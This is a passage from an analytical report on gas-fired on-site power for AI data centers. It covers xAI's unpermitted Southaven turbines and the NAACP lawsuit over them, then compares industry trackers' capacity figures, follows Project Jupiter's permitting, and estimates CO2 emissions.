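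The NAACP describes the trailers as 100 feet long and more than 200,000 pounds each, according to *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*, a summary of the case by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. xAI laid concrete pads under them and installed at least ten transformers, which the NAACP takes as a sign that the company meant to generate power there for a long time.

The first three turbines arrived on August 1, 2025. By November, 18 were supplying the data center, and in December the total reached 27, with a capacity of 495 MW. Satellite images from mid-April 2026 showed 33. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) put the number at 57 by June. In July, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 59, based on emails from regulators. By the end of that month there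 were 69, with a capacity of about 1,775 MW.

Only the 14 smallest of the first 33 turbines had selective catalytic reduction (SCR) to cut NOx emissions. The NAACP's engineering expert estimated that the first 27 turbines could emit 1,733 tons of NOx a year, nearly seven times the major-source threshold, and that the first 33 could emit 2,508 tons. The first 27 could also emit about 19 tons of formaldehyde a year, almost twice the threshold for a single toxic pollutant.

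xAI did apply for a permit, but for different machines. Its subsidiary MZX Tech filed the application on August 22, 2025, and on March 11, 2026, Mississippi approved 41 permanent turbines with a capacity of 1.2 GW. The company's consultants estimated that these would emit almost 425 tons of NOx a year. If both estimates assume full output all year, the permanent plant would emit about 0.04 g per kWh and the 27 temporary turbines about 0.36 g, or roughly ten times as much for the same electricity.

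The permit took less than seven months, which is short compared with the wait for a grid connection. But xAI could not legally start building a major source until it had the permit, and by then its temporary turbines had been powering Colossus 2 for months. Under Mississippi's rules, a later permit does not excuse an owner who built without one.

### The agreement to remove the temporary turbines

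At the end of July 2026, xAI agreed with Mississippi's regulator to remove all the temporary turbines, according to Nguyen (2026), in *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*. Campbell (2026), in *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*, reports that removal will take a year, so the last turbines should leave by July 2027. The agreement came when the first turbines were about to complete 12 months on the site, after which even Mississippi would no longer have counted them as temporary.

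xAI had shut off 11 by August 31, according to SuperTalk Mississippi's *SpaceXAI shuts off 11 temporary turbines powering Southaven data center* (2026). That left 58 to go in the remaining 11 months.

The company's need for power is growing. *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) reported in early November that Musk expected one new data center to start operating by the end of that month and another in December. The permanent plant will have about 575 MW less capacity than the temporary fleet had at its peak, so xAI will probably need more grid power or more permits. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines* reports that new turbines have already arrived and that their permits raised concerns about carbon monoxide.

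### The NAACP's lawsuit

The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue polluters. On February 13, 2026, the NAACP notified xAI, Mississippi and the EPA that it intended to sue, and on April 14 it sued xAI and MZX Tech. It argues that the companies needed an ordinary state construction permit, a major-source permit and approval for their toxic emissions, and had none of these. It also argues that Mississippi's letter does not excuse the companies, because a state agency has no authority to waive federal requirements.

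The NAACP wants the court to stop the turbines until xAI has permits and proper controls, and to impose fines of up to $124,426 per day of violation. A shutdown order threatens xAI more than the fines do. At the rents quoted earlier, even 300 MW of computing would bring in more than $8 million a day, so the maximum daily fine for a single violation is about 1.5% of that revenue. The court could find several violations and fine xAI for each.

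On May 6 the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction, which would halt the turbines while the case continues. The court scheduled a hearing on the evidence for August 24. Reports of the October rulings mention no injunction, so the request was probably still undecided at the start of November.

### How xAI, Mississippi and the Justice Department replied

xAI asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the NAACP had no standing to sue, that the turbines were mobile sources and that it had relied on the state's letter. It also argued that citizen suits violate the Constitution, because they hand private groups the government's power to enforce the law.

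Mississippi opposed the suit too. Governor Tate Reeves urged "immediate action to intervene and protect these vital state and national interests". The state warned that a shutdown would seriously disrupt its economy and upset the Act's division of work between state and federal regulators.

The Justice Department went further and tried to end the case. Its *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), filed on June 15, starts from the government's undisputed right to join any citizen suit under the Act. The department argued that if the government joins as a plaintiff, it gains a plaintiff's right to drop the case. It also argued that because any fines would go to the Treasury, the NAACP was in effect enforcing federal law, a job that Article II of the Constitution gives to the executive branch. The department added that the court had no role in reviewing its reasons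 for seeking dismissal.

It still gave reasons, mostly about national security. Cameron Stanley, a Pentagon official, said in a declaration that xAI's Grok was one of only three AI models suitable for critical military work on classified networks. He said Grok had helped American forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury, and warned that limits on energy or computing would hold back future versions. That is a reason to keep xAI supplied with power, but it doesn't affect whether the turbines needed permits.

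The Act clearly lets the government block many citizen suits by bringing its own case against the polluter and pursuing it diligently. Neither the EPA nor Mississippi had done so. Kanu and Wittenberg (2026) reported in *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* that in July the EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, joined the effort to dismiss the suit. This was awkward for the agency because its own January rule had undercut xAI's main defense.

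### The October rulings

On October 19, Judge Debra Brown ruled on the government's motion. She allowed the EPA's administrator to join the case but held that the Act does not let the government end a citizen suit on its own, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026).

The government had already appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, on September 18, arguing that the judge's delay amounted to a refusal. xAI supported the government's request to pause the case and told the appeals court that the military "relies on Grok for targeting operations in an ongoing military conflict", according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). The Fifth Circuit denied the pause, and Brown held that the appeal was premature.

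On October 23 the government filed its own complaint in the case, asking Brown to declare that the suit cannot continue over its objection, according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026). The complaint repeats much of the argument she had just rejected, but it may put the government in a better position to appeal.

On October 30 Brown also rejected xAI's motion to dismiss. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes her three main holdings: the NAACP has standing under the Act, the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's federally approved air plan, and citizen suits are constitutional. Stan's *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (2026) reports her reasoning on the last point, that citizens who sue in their own name over harm to themselves "are not exercising the federal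 government's executive power". Brown accepted that the state had "fairly notified" xAI of its view but held that this view did not bind the court.

Neither ruling decides whether xAI broke the law. The NAACP still has to prove its facts, including how much the turbines could emit. If it does, the court would then have to choose a remedy. But unless an appeals court reverses the second ruling, xAI has lost its main legal argument for running without permits. The court may still set a lower fine because of the state's letter. Each turbine xAI removes also makes an order to stop less important, but removing turbines would not cancel fines for past violations.

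### Pollution and noise near the turbines

The tonnages in the lawsuit are estimates of what the turbines could emit. Actual emissions were probably lower because the turbines did not all run at full output all year. Aerial thermal images of Southaven taken on October 31, 2025, showed at least nine of the 18 turbines operating.

The NAACP claims that the plant was by far the largest industrial source of NOx in the Memphis area, but it bases this on a comparison of potential emissions with actual ones. It compares the 1,733 tons that 27 turbines could emit with the 743 tons that the next-largest source emitted in 2020, according to federal data. The turbines would have had to produce about 43% of their potential emissions to match that source. They may well have done so, but the comparison does not prove it.

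Air monitors in Memphis and in DeSoto County, which includes Southaven, have recorded ozone above the federal standard for several years. DeSoto County still officially meets the standard, so the 250-ton threshold applies there. High-ozone days in the county have been increasing since 2019, long before xAI arrived. The readings show that the area had little room for more pollution, but they cannot establish how much the turbines added.

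Air tests commissioned by the city of Memphis near Colossus 1 in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they measured. The tests did not measure ozone, which forms downwind as NOx reacts in sunlight, and a few days of sampling provide little evidence of air quality over a whole summer.

xAI's own permit application contains some of the most useful modeling. MZX Tech's consultants found that pollution from the permanent plant would exceed "significant impact levels" as far as 20 kilometers away. These are screening levels that regulators use to decide whether a plant needs closer study, so exceeding them does not mean that the air is unsafe. The first 33 temporary turbines could emit almost six times as much NOx as the plant in that model. Their effect on the ground would also depend on the weather and the height of their stacks, so it would not necessarily be six times as large.

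Residents also complain about noise. One NAACP member, a nurse who lives less than a mile from the Southaven plant, can hear the turbines inside her home and has had to wear earplugs at night.

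## How much on-site capacity is real

American data centers had about 2 GW of on-site generating capacity running in mid-2026. Published totals for planned or ordered capacity that year ranged from 56 GW to 189 GW. The publishers count different things, and most of the plants they list have not been built.

### What each tracker counts

BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, found 114 GW of planned on-site gas generation worldwide (Bloomberg Law, *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says*, 2026). Cleanview, a company that tracks power projects, looked only at the United States. Its count rose from 56 GW in the first edition of its report, *Bypassing the Grid*, to about 90 GW in the mid-2026 edition (Thomas), and later to 97 GW. Martos (2026) counted 189 GW of gas plants for American data centers in Global Energy Monitor's database. Holbrook and colleagues count only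 binding orders for generating equipment and reach 75 GW.

| Tracker and date | Region | Total | What it counts | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF, March 2026, from Bloomberg Law | World; almost 90% of projects are American | 114 GW planned, 2 GW operating | On-site gas plants at data centers, 115 projects | Permits, news reports and company announcements |
| Cleanview, February 2026 | US | 56 GW | Behind-the-meter plants at any stage, 46 projects | Permits and equipment deals |
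| Thomas for Cleanview, mid-2026 | US | About 90 GW, including 2 GW operating (later 97 GW) | The same, 59 projects | Permits, company and utility filings, press releases and satellite images |
| Martos for Global Energy Monitor, August 2026 | US | 189 GW, none yet operating | Gas plants of 50 MW or more built mainly for data centers | Plant-by-plant database |
| Holbrook and colleagues for SemiAnalysis, September 2026 | Not stated | 75 GW ordered; about 3 GW of IT capacity running by year-end | Binding orders for behind-the-meter AI sites | Manufacturers' orders, matched to projects |

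Global Energy Monitor has the largest total partly because it includes any plant dedicated to data centers, on either side of the meter. A utility plant that supplies one campus over the grid could qualify. The total also includes proposals at the earliest stage. More than half of its data center projects have no named turbine or engine maker, and almost a quarter have no start year.

BloombergNEF and SemiAnalysis sell research to investors, and Cleanview sells its project data. SemiAnalysis also advises clients on which equipment makers will gain from on-site power, so a fast-growing market is good for its business. Its project list is behind a paywall, which makes the 75 GW figure hard for outsiders to check. Global Energy Monitor publishes its work openly and supports a shift to clean energy.

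Trackers disagree even on how much capacity is under construction. Thomas's status table puts it at 1.1 GW, BloombergNEF at about 7.5 GW and Global Energy Monitor at 16.9 GW. Thomas also uses 7.8 GW in a forecast for 2027. That figure is higher because it includes projects where work has begun on the data center but not on its power plant.

The two estimates are closer on how much capacity is running. Thomas found 1,990 MW running in mid-2026, of which xAI had 1,498 MW, Crusoe's campus in Abilene 360 MW and a Vantage data center in Virginia 132 MW. Thomas expected 2.8–3.2 GW by the end of the year. Holbrook and colleagues expected about 3 GW of IT capacity, which would normally need more than 4 GW of generators to cover cooling and spares. Timing may explain part of the gap. Thomas used satellite images from May, before xAI's Southaven fleet reached its peak. Holbrook and colleagues also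 expected OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County to start up soon, while Thomas thought most of its power would come in 2027.

### Telling a project from an announcement

Lenders usually want a developer to have a long-term power contract with a reliable customer before they fund a plant. Customers want a believable schedule, but the developer cannot offer one until it has paid deposits on equipment, and it needs the lenders' money for that. Few developers can pay for the plant themselves, because it costs about $5 billion per GW of IT capacity.

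Fermi America's Project Matador in Texas, planned for up to 17 GW, stalled because Fermi had no tenant and so could not raise the money to build. Fermi had bought used and surplus turbines, and its website described the project as under construction. But Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reported in June 2026 that satellite images had shown no noticeable activity for months.

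Fermi's turbines also show that having equipment does not guarantee a project will be built. A binding order is still better evidence than a press release, because the buyer has usually paid a deposit. In February Cleanview found equipment deals at about two-thirds of the projects it tracked. However, Holbrook and colleagues report that some buyers order turbines without a site, and others have resold turbines after their projects failed. SemiAnalysis tries to exclude speculative purchases by matching each order to a project, but it cannot predict which projects will fail.

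An air permit may be weak evidence that a plant will be built. One Texas developer paid a $900 fee for a proposed 560 MW fuel-cell plant and received authorization 26 days after the state got the application. The state checked that the equipment met a standard set of emission limits, but not whether the developer had a tenant, financing, fuel cells or gas. Plants that have a permit but have not started construction make up 36% of Cleanview's total.

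Satellite images can show whether anyone is building the power plant itself. In May 2026, Thomas could see 18 of the 32 engines planned for the first phase of EdgeConneX's campus in New Albany, Ohio. In Shackelford County, five data center buildings were under construction, but no generators were visible yet.

### Gas for Nexus Hubbard

A nearby pipeline is useful only if it has room for another customer. Under a firm contract, the pipeline company reserves capacity for a set amount of gas each day, while under an interruptible contract it can cut the customer off when the pipeline is full. The size of the firm contract therefore shows how large a plant the developer can count on running.

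The Nexus Hubbard campus in Texas has contracted for 150 million cubic feet of gas a day from the pipeline company Energy Transfer. Gas flowing at that rate carries about 1,900 MW of heat. Engines that convert 40% of it into electricity would produce:

1,900 MW × 0.40 = 760 MW

Holbrook and colleagues estimate that the engines on order have a capacity of about 750 MW. The campus is seeking an air permit for 5,230 MW, about seven times as much. Even if a third of the generators in the application were spares, the campus would need more than four times the gas it has contracted.

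The developer may intend to sign more gas contracts, or it may have asked for a large permit to keep its options open. A tracker could count 5,230 MW for the campus if it relies on permit applications, or 750 MW if it relies on gas contracts. Thomas mentions a rumored deal with Anthropic, which neither side had confirmed by mid-2026.

### Project Jupiter

Oracle's Project Jupiter in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, has buildings but no power. The campus is meant to provide its tenant, OpenAI, with 1.3 GW of IT capacity, and Bloom is to supply up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells. The county approved $165 billion in bonds for the project.

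The developers originally planned to use gas turbines. On November 17, 2025, they applied for permits for two separate plants, each with proposed emissions just below the 250-ton threshold for major-source review. The eastern plant could emit 521 tons of NOx a year, but the developers proposed a cap of 248.9 tons. New Mexico's Environment Department decided that it could not enforce a limit so close to the threshold in practice, so the developers lowered both caps to 245 tons. The plan also depended on regulators treating the plants as separate sources, because their combined caps of 490 tons exceeded the threshold.

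The applications drew more than 7,000 public comments. The department agreed to hold a hearing and postponed its decision from April 22 to July 21, according to News From The States. On April 27 the developers withdrew both applications and said they would use fuel cells instead. The new design would emit about 37 tons of NOx a year, 92% less than the turbines, but it needed a new permit.

In July, the Project Jupiter air permit hearing was scheduled for October 19, according to *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park* (D'Ammassa, 2026). Officials then moved it up to September 14. Source NM reported that a lawyer for Yucca Growth Infrastructure, one of the developers, argued for an early hearing and said the company would lose $325 million a month starting in November.

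In August the New Mexico Supreme Court put the hearing on hold. New Energy Economy, a clean energy group, had argued that the hearing was premature because the pipeline that would supply the fuel cells still lacked approval, News From The States reported. On September 1 the justices refused to let part of the process resume, but they lifted the stay on September 17 (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*).

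The department had to decide on the permit by November 23, but a new hearing officer scheduled the hearing for December 7 (Bowling, 2026, *Data center Project Jupiter air quality permit hearing set for early December*). At the end of October, neither the department nor the hearing officer would rule on the conflict (Searchlight New Mexico, 2026, *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit*). In early November, the developers sought a delay for the first time, joining the state in asking for a later hearing (Gentin, 2026, *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter*). The November deadline appears to have passed without a decision, since none had been reported by December 5.

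The pipeline is also late. Transwestern, a subsidiary of Energy Transfer, plans to build the 17.8-mile Green Chile line to the site. It could carry 400 million cubic feet a day, enough for all 2.45 GW if the fuel cells turn about half of the gas's energy into electricity. The contract called for gas by August 15, 2026. By then the state's land commissioner had twice refused to let the developer build on state trust land, according to KANW (2026). The day before the deadline, Transwestern postponed the date to February 1, 2027.

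FERC, the federal regulator of interstate pipelines, set December 3 as the deadline for federal decisions on the pipeline (FERC, 2026). *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission's review* (Bowling, 2026) reported in October that the state's attorney general had called FERC's review "inadequate".

In September, Holbrook and colleagues expected the first gas in April or May 2027 and full power in mid-2028. That may be optimistic. A 13-mile pipeline for new power plants in Louisiana is due to take 19 months from federal application to first gas. Transwestern applied to build the Green Chile pipeline in January 2026, so at the same pace it would open in August 2027.

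Construction of Project Jupiter's power plant had not started as of October, according to Gentin (2026), in *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues*. Yet Thomas includes the project in the 7.8 GW listed as under construction, and SemiAnalysis almost certainly includes it in its 75 GW of binding orders.

### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Thomas expects 5–13 GW of on-site capacity to be running by the end of 2027. Reaching 13 GW would require every project with a signed tenant to finish on time. Project Jupiter almost certainly won't finish on time, and leaving it out lowers the maximum to about 10.5 GW.

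Other projects have run into similar trouble. Microsoft agreed to pay Nebius $17.4 billion for computing at a data center in Vineland, New Jersey, to be delivered in nine stages. Seven of the stages depended on a 400 MW gas plant starting in 2026, but Nebius struggled to get an air permit and switched to fuel cells.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues are much more optimistic. In June 2026 they forecast more than 40 GW of behind-the-meter data centers by 2028. They assume that American developers will add 84 GW of data centers a year by 2030, four times as much as in 2026, while the grid gains only about 20 GW a year for all new customers. On-site plants would have to supply the rest, powering well over half of new data centers from 2028.

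The forecast subtracts grid growth from new data center capacity, so an error in either number changes the result. In 2030, 84 GW of new data centers minus 20 GW of grid growth leaves 64 GW for on-site plants. If the grid grows by 35 GW a year, as Kann guessed, the remainder falls to 49 GW. Both results would be higher after accounting for the new grid capacity that other customers will use. The 84 GW is also uncertain, since developers who cannot get enough power will build fewer data centers.

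Developers may be unable to install as much on-site power as they are forecast to need. Even starting from the top of Thomas's range, they would have to add 27 GW in one year to reach 40 GW by the end of 2028. Bloom was making about 1 GW of fuel cells a year in mid-2026 and planned to double that by the end of the year. INNIO made 3.5 GW of engines in 2025. The 75 GW of orders suggests that buyers have reserved enough equipment, but much of it may arrive after 2028.

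### Would ordered plants do better than the historical rate?

Developers have completed only about 30% of the gas plants they proposed in the United States. At that rate, 57 GW of Global Energy Monitor's 189 GW and 29 GW of Cleanview's 97 GW would be completed.

The rate is probably too low for SemiAnalysis's 75 GW. It includes proposals that collapsed before anyone bought equipment, whereas the buyers behind the 75 GW have made firm purchases. Turbines are also scarce, so someone will probably use them even if the original project fails, although that may be a utility rather than a data center.

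Projects can still fail at a late stage. Since 2020, developers have abandoned about 24 GW of power projects in PJM's region after signing grid connection agreements, including 13.5 GW of gas plants. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues attribute this largely to permit denials, supply delays and failed financing. An off-grid plant avoids the connection queue but faces the same three problems.

For ordered equipment, 30% is therefore better used as a cautious lower estimate than as a forecast. Even that would be about 22 GW, or 11 times the capacity running in mid-2026. For projects that have only been announced, 30% may be too high, because the historical average includes plants that were much further along in development.

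### Carbon dioxide from running, ordered and announced plants

Burning natural gas releases about 0.2 metric tons of carbon dioxide (CO2) per MWh of heat. A plant with an efficiency of 40%, a reasonable average for a mix of simple-cycle turbines and engines, therefore emits about 0.5 tons per MWh of electricity. If its average output is 70% of nameplate capacity, which allows for spare generators, it produces as much in a year as it would in 6,132 hours at full output. For each GW:

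1,000 MW × 6,132 hours × 0.5 tons = about 3.1 million tons a year

| Capacity | GW | CO2 per year |
|---|---|---|
| Operating in mid-2026 | 2 | 6 million tons |
| On order, SemiAnalysis | 75 | 230 million tons |
| Planned, Cleanview's latest total | 97 | 300 million tons |
| In development, Global Energy Monitor | 189 | 580 million tons |

The last estimate is probably too high because engines and turbines without heat recovery make up only about half of Global Energy Monitor's total. If the average efficiency were 50%, the estimate would fall to about 460 million tons.

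Under these assumptions, a published estimate of 200 million tons of emissions a year corresponds to about 65 GW of capacity. Cleanview's 97 GW would emit that amount only if the plants averaged 47% of nameplate output or developers left about a third of the capacity unbuilt. If developers complete 30% of the 97 GW, emissions would be about 90 million tons a year.

Project Jupiter provides a check on the method. D'Ammassa reports projected emissions of 10.1 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, or 9.2 million metric tons if the figure is in short tons. That is 0.43 metric tons per MWh if 2.45 GW runs at full output all year. The same method gives 0.41 metric tons per MWh for fuel cells that are 49% efficient.

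All these estimates are gross emissions. They don't subtract what power plants on the grid would have emitted to supply the same data centers. If off-grid data centers emit 60–80% more than grid-supplied ones, as Hausfather estimates, about 40% of the emissions in the table would be additional.
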